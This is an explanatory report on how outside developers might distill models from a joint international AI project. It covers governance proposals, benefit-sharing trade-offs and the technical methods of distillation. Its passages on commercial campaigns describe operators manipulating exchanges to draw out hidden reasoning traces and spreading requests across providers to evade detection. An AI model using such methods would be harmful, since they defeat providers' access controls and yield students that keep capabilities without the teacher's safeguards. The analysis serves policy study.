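# Distillation of a joint international AI project's models by outside developers

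## What is a joint AI project, and what is distillation?

A joint AI project is a proposed organisation in which several states together develop the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, work that private companies do today. Several proposals would give the rest of the world controlled access, meaning that people and firms elsewhere could send requests to the project's models and receive answers, on conditions that the project sets. Distillation is the training of one AI model on the outputs of another. Anyone who receives a model's answers can store them and use them to train their own model. A project set up to keep the most advanced AI under the control of a few states might therefore pass some of its models' abilities to outsiders with every answer.

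### Joint projects

One design for a joint AI project is "Intelsat for AGI", from Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a set of papers and research notes on how governments might build very advanced AI together. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI as capable as human experts across a wide range of fields. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. The United States would lead it, and countries outside the project would receive a broad share of the benefits. Forethought notes that proposals for projects meant to manage AI's risks generally require all frontier development, meaning work on the most capable general-purpose models of the day, to happen inside the project. Under that rule, today's leading companies would have to join or give up their main work.

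As of early December 2026, no group of states appears to be running such a project. The closest is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory that Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December. According to *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), a press release from the Élysée, the French president's office, private partners including the chipmaker AMD have initially committed €800 million over five years. The participating states plan to add 100 million hours a year on graphics processors, the chips developers use to train AI. That equals about 11,400 chips running continuously.

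EFAI has not yet started work. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start date, and Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that the founders still have to choose a director, create two legal bodies and reserve the computing time. They plan research on models of the physical world, simulation and tools for science, to run alongside the work of European companies. They also want the laboratory to practise open science, but have not settled the licences for its models or weights. If they publish the weights, EFAI will not be able to control access to the models, and most of the difficulties with distillation will not arise.

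Scholars often suggest CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, as a template for a joint AI project. In October 2026, CERN agreed to build an AI model with the French company Mistral, but that model will learn from simulated particle collisions and serve physicists, according to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*.

### Models and how people reach them

The models at issue take in text, images or code and produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A model is made up of its weights, the numbers set by training, and anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. The weights fit in a single file. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Helen Toner (2026) put the size of that file at several terabytes for today's leading models. Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on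 OpenAI's board until 2023.

Developers set the weights in stages. During pretraining, the model processes trillions of words of text, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the model a little better at predicting the next token. Fine-tuning continues the training on a far smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples to teach the model skills such as following instructions or writing working code.

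The leading American companies mostly keep their models' weights on servers they control and sell the use of the models. A customer's software sends requests and receives responses through an API (application programming interface); one request and its response make up an exchange. Many current models also produce a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that comes before the final answer, which companies often hide from customers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, so the developer cannot count those users' requests or close their accounts.

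### Distillation

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. Suppose a developer has a small model that makes mistakes in school algebra. The developer sends several thousand problems to a stronger model through its API and asks for the working as well as the answer. For the equation 3x + 7 = 22, the reply might be "Subtract 7 from both sides to get 3x = 15, then divide by 3 to get x = 5." The developer discards the replies with wrong final answers and fine-tunes the small model on the rest. Because the examples include the steps, the student can learn a method and apply it to new equations. The developer pays for the API requests but doesn't have to hire anyone to write solutions.

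A real case of about this size appears in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translating them with a second OpenAI model and assembling 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer said the appeal was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query. Once the developer has saved the answers, it no longer needs the teacher model, and it keeps the examples even if the teacher's owner closes its account.

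Toner traces the method to Google researchers who devised it in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Developers of language models now often use it to make training data in bulk. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a student can learn from the teacher's reasoning and its judgments about which answers are better and why, as well as from the answers themselves.

Developers routinely distil their own models because smaller models cost less to run. Google, for example, makes its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models in this way. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one of the companies that say others have distilled their models without permission. Its complaint, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), still calls the technique "widely used and legitimate". Distillation is unauthorised when the teacher model's owner has forbidden it.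 OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models.

An outside developer can also obtain capabilities without using a model's outputs. A thief who copies the weights gets the whole model without needing the team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. A developer who hires a rival's staff gets what they know, and Toner points out that a valuable secret about how to train a model may take only a sentence or two to state. Distillation yields less than stealing the weights. According to Toner, it can only be one part of a longer training process and cannot copy a whole model.

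Distillation also requires no break-in. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who manipulated their exchanges with the company's models to bring out reasoning that OpenAI meant to keep hidden, without breaking encryption or compromising a database. A joint project could guard its weights perfectly, keep all its staff, and still suffer capability leakage, the gain in an outside developer's models from access to the project's models.

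### Outside developers

An outside developer is any firm, laboratory or state body that trains AI models and is not part of the joint project, even if its home state is a member. Four kinds matter here.

Laboratories in non-member states are beyond the reach of the members' courts and may have their own government's support. The closest current equivalents are Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, which Anthropic and several US agencies accuse of distilling American models on a large scale.

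Outside developers also include firms in member states that the project's rules bar from frontier training. A company that trains frontier models now and had to stop would still employ experienced researchers and might still own many chips, and it could partly keep up by distilling the project's models. Member states could police these firms more easily than foreign laboratories because they could inspect the firms and take them to court.

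A business that builds products on the project's models and pays for every request has reason to move a repetitive task onto a small model of its own. According to The Straits Times, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan reported work of this type in February 2026. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems, and used the plans to help train a smaller model to organise such work. Anthropic lists a massive volume of requests in a few areas and highly repetitive prompts as hallmarks of distillation, but an honest business automating one task may well send similar requests, which makes distillation harder to spot.

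Finally, public research groups distil models for their research. Toner says this is common among academics and that people largely accept it as long as the researchers are not building a commercial competitor. But research groups often publish their data and models, which developers with other aims can then use. The kinds of developer also overlap. The Meituan work, for example, involved both a university and a business.

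### The question in two parts

Does access to a joint project's models always pass some capability to outside developers? And does it pass on enough to matter?

The first part depends on whether a project can give helpful answers that don't work as training examples. The algebra case suggests why this is hard, since the written steps that help a human reader also train the student. Even one small skill passing to the student would be enough to settle this part.

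The second part could be measured by how many months sooner an outside developer reaches a given level of capability than it would have without access. Another possible measure is how dangerous the student model is. OpenAI warns that a student can acquire a teacher's skills in cybersecurity or biology without the safeguards that would make the teacher refuse a harmful request, and that a student trained on harmless coding help may learn things that are also useful to an attacker. The two measures can give different results, because a student that remains far behind the project's models in general could still acquire one hazardous skill.

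People who follow the commercial cases disagree about how much developers gain from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The NSA, CISA and FBI call it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy in their advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Toner, who testified five months before the advisory came out, thought there was too little public evidence to tell how much distillation contributes, but considered it unlikely to be the sole or even the primary cause. Her more cautious view deserves some weight because the officials and the people close to Chinese developers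 each have a side to defend.

### Evidence from commercial models

No joint project has yet offered any models, so nobody has observed outside developers distilling them. Commercial companies have sold access to strong models for years, and in 2026 several published findings from their own records. Anthropic, for instance, reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed them to three Chinese developers. These companies have a commercial reason to stress the threat, and their situation differs from a joint project's.

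A company sells API access for revenue, so it loses money when a check turns away honest customers, and Toner describes a standing trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use. A publicly funded project could accept slower sign-up and fewer users. Commercial distillers want a competitive product at lower cost, while a state shut out of a joint project might want the capability for its own security and might spend far more than a firm would to get it.

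The customers would probably differ too. Commercial providers serve many private accounts, and proxy resellers, which pass on requests from undisclosed customers, can hide among them. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A project that dealt only with governments and a short list of institutions would be harder to deceive in this way, but it would also find it harder to cut anyone off. A company can quickly close a suspicious account, but a project that withdrew access from a state to which it had promised benefits would face a diplomatic dispute.

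The Straits Times notes that distillation is not in itself illegal, and the American companies treat the campaigns against them as breaches of contract under their terms of service. States that founded a project by treaty could ban unauthorised distillation in the treaty and in their own laws, which no company can do. However, the treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and many of the laboratories with the most to gain from distillation would be in other countries.

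The number of teachers probably limits the comparison most. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, six Chinese companies drew on versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and deliberately spread their requests over several providers so that no single one could detect the operation. A distiller blocked by one company can therefore turn to another, and one company's count of exchanges may include only part of what the distiller collected. If a joint project alone had frontier models, a developer it blocked would have no equal teacher, and the project would receive all the requests itself. But it would lose the kind of help Anthropic got from other companies, which had seen the same actors on their own platforms and confirmed some of its findings.

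Even so, outside developers could still distill from other models. Most Chinese developers release their best models for anyone to download, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts China's best models about six months behind the best American ones. Copies would remain available after the project began, but they would become less useful for distillation as the project's own models moved ahead. Developers would have to distill from the project's models to get capabilities the older ones lacked.

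## Why would a joint project give outsiders access to its models?

A joint project could prevent all distillation by letting nobody outside use its models, but most people who have designed such projects want to allow some access, because it is one of the few things a project could offer the states it leaves out. The main proposals differ in who would get access and what those states would have to give up in return.

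### Intelsat for AGI

The most detailed offer is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill that ends with a plain-English draft treaty. MacAskill shared it as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

MacAskill's founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and countries that the chip industry depends on, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would invest in the project, vote on its decisions, share its profits and stop training frontier models outside it. A country that stayed out but agreed to stop frontier training would be a state in good standing. It would receive "cheap restricted API access", the right to trade in AI products, a pledge that nobody would use AI to violate its sovereignty, and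 some of the project's equity. He reserves 10 per cent of the equity for these states, dividing half of it equally between countries and half by population. Countries that refused the terms would get none of this, and members would cut them out of AI-related trade.

The offer of access is meant to enforce the rules by giving even countries that don't want to join a reason to follow minimal safety standards. MacAskill also wants countries outside the project to benefit from it, so that they have less reason to steal the weights, spy on the project, or cut corners on safety in a race to catch up.

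The treaty's terms are less generous than those in MacAskill's summary. A state in good standing may buy API access to the models that the project has "chosen to make open-access", but the treaty, unlike the summary, does not call this access "cheap". Deciding when to deploy a model takes two-thirds of the votes, so the United States, with 52 per cent, could block a deployment but could not approve one alone. A state could therefore give up frontier training and get access only to the project's weaker models.

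The draft also leaves room for distillation. A state keeps its good standing if it has verifiably not tried to train a model using more than 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, a measure of the arithmetic used in training) without permission, and has not launched cyberattacks or other aggression against members. The project would own the intellectual property in its models, but no clause restricts what customers may do with the models' answers. A national laboratory could buy millions of exchanges and train a student model on them below the threshold, and its government would still be in good standing. The draft's definition of "secure" doesn't prevent this. It requires that nobody can steal the models or realistically alter them into unsafe ones, but training a student creates a new model without doing either.

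### The Frontier AI Collaborative and MAGIC

The access a joint project offers outsiders depends on its purpose. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would develop advanced AI, or buy it from companies, and distribute it internationally. The paper compares the Collaborative to Gavi, which funds vaccination in poorer countries, and to the nuclear fuel bank run by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

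The Collaborative would aim partly to help people whom the market serves badly. Private companies may build models that work poorly in some languages, or may charge more than many countries can pay. Ho and colleagues add that companies may restrict API access to keep others from imitating their models, which could rule out uses with large social benefits. On this view, part of the Collaborative's purpose would be to offer access with fewer of the restrictions that make distillation harder.

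The other purpose, which Ho and colleagues call more speculative, is political. Countries could earn membership and access to the Collaborative's safe technology by agreeing to regulate AI more strictly or to limit its military use. States might also race less if they could rely on technology from a strong neutral coalition, because falling behind would matter less.

Ho and colleagues noted that this could spread dangerous capabilities, and that widely deployed models may be difficult to protect from imitation. They suggested excluding states that are likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, or admitting only states that accept a system of AI governance. They left open whether the Collaborative could have technology strong enough to improve international stability and still keep dangerous systems from spreading.

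*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a much more closed design. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would forbid everyone else to train models with more than a set amount of computing power. The suggested limit is 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of MacAskill's later figure. MAGIC's specialised hardware would stay off the internet, its scientists' work would be compartmentalised, and non-compete clauses would keep them from joining similar projects after they left.

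At least at first, MAGIC's members would share its results but not use its models. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the earliest results to be scientific breakthroughs from narrow AI systems, which handle a single kind of task, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. MAGIC would check that each result was safe and then give it to every member, at little or no extra cost per country. General-purpose systems would come later, if MAGIC judged them safe enough, and member states might then deploy them.

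A finished result, such as a new drug, gives an outside developer far less to train on than a model that answers any question put to it. But members also get far less from it, because they can't use the system on problems they choose themselves. Hausenloy and colleagues recognise that including more countries may weaken security. As a compromise, they propose that many countries join the moratorium but few take part in the research, and they think the economic gains and greater safety would persuade the others to sign. They are wary even of sharing methods with researchers from member states, because a technique that gets the same ability from a smaller model could make the largest existing models much more capable.

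Another plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would halt the advance of dangerous AI capabilities while preserving access to current, safe applications. Outside developers could still distil the models already in use, but they would have no stronger models to distil while the halt lasted.

### Three ways to share benefits

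API access is only one way to share the gains from AI. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), divides benefit sharing into three approaches. A country or company can share the resources that go into AI, such as chips, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. It can share access to finished systems through applications, APIs or open-weight models. Or it can share the proceeds, for example as cash transfers or equity.

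Dennis and colleagues also separate three motives for sharing benefits. Some supporters want poorer countries to grow faster. Others want those countries to achieve technological self-determination, meaning the capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to their own values and interests. The third motive is geopolitical. Governments may share benefits to win allies, gain markets or persuade other states to accept safety rules. These motives can call for different kinds of sharing. Cash suits a country that wants growth, because its government can spend the money on anything, but it won't by itself give the country an AI industry.

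GovAI's paper concentrates on the cost of access. In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, so a year's subscription cost at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. Governments could subsidise access, companies could charge less in poorer countries, and better engineering could make models cheaper to run. *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, reports that participants in an expert workshop proposed going further by making datasets, models and APIs widely available as public infrastructure, as India has done with digital payments.

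Offering cheap access to poorer countries would also make distillation cheaper. Dennis and colleagues warn that customers elsewhere could get the low price by using virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. A developer that wanted millions of exchanges with a model would gain more from this than an ordinary subscriber, so a project that set prices by country would have to check where its customers really were.

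Dennis and colleagues treat data as a resource and API access as a separate kind of sharing, but distillation blurs this division. They note that developers increasingly train on synthetic data, which AI systems generate, and that making a lot of good synthetic data takes a powerful model. A project that sold a powerful model's answers would therefore also be sharing a development resource, even if it meant only to provide a service.

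### What could go wrong with sharing

Dennis and colleagues identify five problems that could affect all three approaches. Sharing may be unnecessary if markets spread AI's benefits anyway. It may be unworkable, since governments often break promises of aid and about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access. Sharing may also increase the dangers from AI. Leading states may refuse to share what they regard as a strategic asset. And powerful states may use the offer to force weaker ones into bad deals.

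Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing could increase the dangers of AI in two ways, and that the harm from either could outweigh the benefits. The more familiar danger is misuse, such as using a model to help make biological weapons or carry out intrusive surveillance. The other is competition. Access and resources can help new developers reach the frontier, which some supporters of benefit sharing want, but the added competition may push every developer to release models sooner and test them less.

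The main proposal for giving outsiders access is "structured access", which means keeping a model behind an API that limits how far customers can change the model's behaviour and helps the provider enforce its rules. This is much safer than publishing the weights, which can make it practically impossible to restrict or recall capabilities once they have spread widely. But structured access controls only the provider's own model, so the provider can't use it to restrict a student model that a customer has already trained on the answers.

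Dennis and colleagues also consider sharing models without the capabilities most relevant to national security, but they expect this to be hard in practice and think it might leave recipients with little of value. It is difficult for a joint project because skills such as advanced programming are useful both to honest customers and to a state that wants to build a rival.

### Access in return for restraint

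The idea of rewarding states for restraint is older than AI. Dennis and colleagues cite "Atoms for Peace", the American programme that promoted peaceful uses of nuclear technology while trying to limit the danger from weapons. According to *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal applies similar reasoning to AI. A coalition of states, probably led by the United States, would share benefits to offset the burdens of regulation, and other countries would accept safety rules and agree not to spread high-risk capabilities.

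MacAskill's offer to states in good standing is a bargain of this kind. The state gives up frontier training, and with it some security and perhaps a future industry, in exchange for access to the project's models. Distillation threatens the bargain because a state could use that access to build the kind of model it had promised not to build.

A government that cares only about its gains and losses keeps its promise when the expected loss from breaking it is greater than the gain. The gain, R, is what the state would get from a rival model of its own, after paying for it. The expected loss is p × P, where p is the chance that the project finds out and P is what the state would lose if the project then withdrew the benefits. Suppose the benefits are worth 100 and the project would catch one cheat in four. The expected loss is 25, so a state that could gain 20 from a rival model keeps its promise.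 If distillation cuts the cost of the rival so that the gain rises to 30, the same state breaks its promise.

More generous access could change the result in either direction. It gives the state more to lose, which raises P, but it also gives the state better training material, which raises R. If distilling breaks no rule, as under MacAskill's draft when the student model stays below the threshold, the state has nothing to lose by it.

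For most countries R is probably small, because they lack the chips and engineers to use the answers well. Lennart Heim, who studies the computing power behind AI, estimated in 2023 that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could gather enough of it for state-of-the-art models. Hausenloy and colleagues, who quote his estimate, expected the number to grow. The bargain is therefore weakest with the states that already have capable laboratories, which are also the states whose restraint matters most.

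A single violation could also weaken the agreement with everyone else. Other states have reason to make concessions for access only if the project's models are clearly better than those anyone can download. Dennis and colleagues observed in early 2025 that most of the world could already use freely downloadable models near the frontier. If a laboratory distilled the project's models and published the resulting model, as most Chinese developers now publish their best models, other states would have less need of the project's API and less reason to keep the promises they made in return for access.

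Withholding access would prevent distillation, but the project would have much less to offer other countries. Those shut out would have a stronger reason to build their own models, and the leading ones might succeed. Under MacAskill's plan, a state in good standing would still have its equity, its trade rights and the pledge on its sovereignty, none of which would give it model outputs to train on. If 150 states qualified, the half of the reserve that he divides equally would give each about 0.03 per cent of the project. That might be a lot of money if AGI transformed the world economy, but a government worried about its security might not accept it as a substitute for using the models. Without access, states would still have some reason not to build their own models, but the project would have to make up for the weaker incentive with money or with threats such as trade exclusion.

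### The case for letting capabilities spread

Some people who favour a joint project doubt that leakage would always harm its aims. In an online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, an earlier Forethought report, one commenter thought that preventing the technology from spreading would be hard or impossible in a multilateral project, and that this alone might defeat the idea. The person replying on the report's behalf agreed that the problem was important, but suggested that some spread might be good because it would reduce the concentration of power. They also suggested limiting the spread through measures such as restricting membership and requiring strong security from contractors, and argued that countries inside the project would have less reason to develop rival models and perhaps publish them.

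The concern about power is serious because a project that held the only frontier models could give its leading member great influence over every country that relied on them. MacAskill himself is worried enough about dictatorship to propose that all founding members hold kill switches for the data centres. A country that could distil a capable student model from the project's models would not depend entirely on the project's goodwill.

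Poorer countries have a similar reason to welcome distillation, because it could protect their self-determination. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country may build its public services around foreign models, and that the supplier could then threaten to cut it off unless it adopts certain policies. A student model on the country's own servers would keep working. Local developers could also adapt it to languages that the leading models handle poorly, or make it small enough to run where computing power is scarce. A provider might try to forbid distillation by banning the development of competing models, and Dennis and colleagues add that such a ban could stop a recipient from building up its own abilities. They cite technology transfers under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, many of which came with restrictive intellectual property clauses that made it harder for recipient countries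 to adapt green technologies to local conditions. They also argue that even rules meant to prevent misuse can concentrate power, and give the example of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which improved security but left a lasting inequality between states with and without nuclear weapons.

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, are more sceptical of the whole offer. They argue that "sharing" can be another name for dependency, and that benefit sharing on American terms would concentrate power further in the United States and China. Earlier schemes give some support to this view. For instance, poorer countries have let researchers use their genetic resources but have usually not received the resulting benefits, such as products for fighting pandemics. A government aware of this history may well want a model it controls, whatever the project promises.

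### The case against

The main reply is that distillation could shorten the project's lead. MacAskill wants the project to have at least a short monopoly so that it can slow down at dangerous moments, and thinks even being able to pause for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. To get far enough ahead, he would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. With a one-year lead, the project could spend six months testing a worrying model and still be ahead, but if distillation cut that lead to three months, the same pause would put it behind.

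A smaller gap could also make other states more eager to race. Dennis and colleagues cite Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), whose models of competition suggest that sharing technology can draw a lagging state into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of, by improving its chance of winning. This weakens the case that access will calm rivals, at least where it helps them build their own models.

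The project could train its models to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon, and could correct or withdraw a model that proved dangerous. But a student model can pick up its teacher's skills without its safeguards, as OpenAI warns, and the project would have no power to correct it. Dennis and colleagues expect poorer countries to have fewer resources for dealing with AI-enabled harm, so some of the people with most reason to value independence could also suffer most.

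Leakage is also a poor way to spread power. Dennis and colleagues stress that data is of limited use without chips and skilled people, so the developers who gain most from distillation will usually be those who already have both. The result might be two or three powerful AI developers instead of one. The new developers would still be some check on the project, and countries with few resources would benefit if one of these developers published its weights. But distillation alone would do little to help those countries train their own models.

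A project that wanted to spread its capabilities could do so openly by publishing the weights of older models, helping countries train engineers or giving them narrow systems for medicine and farming, which Dennis and colleagues consider less risky than general-purpose ones. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines the sharing of technology and economic gains with rules against spreading dangerous capabilities. Sharing capabilities this way would let the project decide what to release and when, and favour states that had kept their promises, whereas unauthorised distillation benefits whoever is most willing to break the rules.

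This is a good argument against relying on leakage, but it won't satisfy everyone who worries about power, because the project would still decide what to share. Under MacAskill's draft, releasing a model's weights would require two-thirds of the votes, the same as deploying it, and the United States could block the release. Governments that doubt they would get a fair share have some reason to keep the option of distillation, even if they accept that it would be dangerous for every state to do the same.

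## How does a developer train a model on another model's outputs?

An outside developer distilling a joint project's models would follow the steps in the algebra example, but with many more questions and more care over each step. More ambitious developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts problems and training makes its better attempts more likely. They can use the teacher to score the attempts. Some of these steps need only the text that any customer receives, while others need information that the project could more easily withhold.

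### Choosing a base model and prompts

The developer has to be able to change the base model's weights, so it often starts with an open-weight model, which another developer may have made. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, the company fine-tuned six models on 800,000 examples. Four were from Alibaba's Qwen family and two were from Meta's Llama family, and the six ranged from 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights.

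The developer then needs prompts, and some produce a much better model than others. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments to test which parts of the procedure matter. Each time, they fine-tuned the same 7-billion-weight Qwen model on a new set of 31,600 examples and tested it on mathematics, programming and science. Some questions came from people on forums and in contests, and others were invented by language models or adapted by them from existing documents. The Qwen model averaged 27.5 on the programming tests with the best source of programming questions, and only 7 with a poor one. Using one or two good sources worked better than mixing eight or sixteen, and it helped to pick questions that a language model rated as difficult.

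A developer who knows which questions produce useful training data needs fewer exchanges with the model for the same gain, so the number of exchanges is only a rough guide to how much capability the developer has copied.

### Collecting and cleaning the answers

A model's answer varies between requests, so the developer can send the same question many times and get a different worked solution each time. Guha and colleagues enlarged their data at least sixteenfold this way, and the extra examples improved the student considerably.

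A weaker model can be the better teacher. In one set of experiments, student models learned more from Alibaba's QwQ-32B than from DeepSeek-R1, although QwQ-32B scored lower on the tests. A joint project therefore could not assume that its second-best models were safe to share. But the students in these experiments were small, and a developer close to the frontier would probably gain less from a weaker teacher.

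Cleaning means removing duplicates and bad answers. For mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the known one, and for code it can run tests. But a correct answer can follow from faulty reasoning, especially in multiple-choice questions, where a guess is sometimes right. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) compared this automatic check with examples picked by hand for sound reasoning. Student models trained on the automatically checked examples did 5 to 11 per cent better, apparently because the looser check left more examples to learn from. Guha and colleagues tried many ways of filtering answers and found that none made a significant difference. Cleaning therefore doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle, at least when only a few of the examples are bad.

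### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

Before a model produces a token, it gives every possible token a score and turns the scores into probabilities. A developer who can see these probabilities learns much more from each exchange than one who sees only the chosen token. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, built their method on this. They used a formula called the softmax, which turns a score zᵢ into a probability qᵢ:

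qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Raising it makes the probabilities more even. Suppose a model that recognises handwritten digits gives an image of a 2 the scores 10 for "2", 4 for "3" and 1 for "7". At temperature 1 the probabilities are about 99.7, 0.25 and 0.01 per cent, so the wrong answers hardly affect training. At temperature 5 they are about 68, 21 and 11 per cent. The student can then learn that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7, which it could not learn from the correct label alone.

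The training software then adjusts the student's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the student is from its target:

L = (1 − w) × T² × (−Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ) + w × (−log q(correct answer))

The first part of the loss is smallest when the student's probabilities, q, match the teacher's, p, with both computed at the same high temperature, T. The second part compares the student's probabilities at temperature 1 with the correct answer, when the developer knows it. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a small weight, w, on the second part. They multiplied the first part by T² because its effect on the student's parameters shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T². Without that factor, the first part would count for about 1/400 as much at temperature 20.

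"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" (2015) describes a test on handwritten digits in which a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When the researchers also trained the smaller network to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the distillation examples. The smaller network still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test, after they corrected a single number that made it answer "3" too rarely. Leaving a subject out of the examples therefore doesn't necessarily keep a model from learning it, although this network was trained on the large one's full probabilities, and digits are much simpler than language.

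### Learning from text alone

Customers of a commercial API usually see only the text. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, worked out what distillation looks like for whole sentences, in their case translations. Ideally, the student would match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible response y to a prompt x:

L = −Σᵧ p(y | x) log q(y | x)

This sum has too many terms to compute, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 possible responses of just 20 tokens. Kim and Rush replaced it with a single teacher response, found by beam search, a method that builds up several likely sentences at once and keeps the best. The loss became −log q(ŷ | x), where ŷ is that response. Reducing it makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

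Beam search needs the teacher's probabilities, so an API customer uses a variant that Kim and Rush mention in a footnote and trains on responses sampled from the teacher. For N prompts and responses, the loss is:

L = −(1/N) Σₙ log q(yₙ | xₙ)

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss. If the student gives it 0.01, it adds about 4.6, and the software makes a much larger correction. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distilling from models such as GPT-5 and Claude, describes training on this loss as the standard method when an API returns only text.

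Training on sampled text gives the same result on average as training on the teacher's probabilities, but it takes more data. If a teacher would continue a sentence with one word 70 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent, a customer who sees the probabilities learns this from one exchange, while one who sees only text needs many. Hiding the probabilities therefore makes distillation more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

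The training is routine. DeepSeek went through its 800,000 examples two or three times in batches of 64, updating the weights between 25,000 and 37,500 times.

### Why reasoning traces teach more than answers

In the earlier equation, 3x + 7 = 22, the correct method gives 5, but so does the useless method of dividing 22 by 3, rounding down and subtracting 2. A student model trained only on answers needs more equations to rule out the useless method. A trace that shows 7 being subtracted and the result divided by 3 rules it out immediately.

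Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, proved a general version of this. They considered a model that writes T tokens, the last of which is its answer, and asked how many examples a student needs to predict that answer. (T here is a length, not a temperature.) If the student sees only answers, the number can grow in proportion to T, though for some kinds of model it grows more slowly or not at all. If the student sees whole traces, the number needed is at most:

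(c / ε) × (log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

Here ε is the error rate the developer will accept, δ is the chance of exceeding it, and c depends on how varied the possible models are. The limit does not depend on the trace length T. If traces grew from 80 tokens to 8,000, a student trained only on answers might need 100 times as many examples, while the limit for a student trained on the traces would stay the same.

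The proof assumes that the student could in principle copy the teacher exactly, which real students cannot do. It covers the number of examples needed, not the computing power needed to learn from them. The benefit also depends on what the trace contains. *CoT Information* (2025) measures how well a trace separates the correct method from wrong ones, and shows that the number of examples needed falls as this measure rises. If a trace adds no information beyond the answer, the student needs as many examples as it would without the trace.

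Guha and colleagues say that training small models on larger models' reasoning traces became possible when models such as DeepSeek-R1 made long traces visible to users. This is one reason companies now hide their traces, though that defence has weaknesses.

### On-policy distillation

A student model trained only on its teacher's answers learns to continue the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own, which contains mistakes that the teacher would not make. If it has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers, it completes a 100-step solution correctly only about 37 per cent of the time.

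On-policy distillation trains the student on its own attempts. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, had the student write a response and then compared its probabilities with the teacher's at every token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes a simple version in which each token the student writes receives a penalty:

penalty = log q(token) − log p(token)

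If the student gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.5, the penalty is about 0.2. If the teacher gives it only 0.01, the penalty is about 4.1. In one of the company's examples, the question was how many ice cubes would be left in a hot frying pan, and the student treated it as plain arithmetic. The highest penalties fell on the words that began the wrong line of reasoning. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty because it followed from the earlier mistakes.

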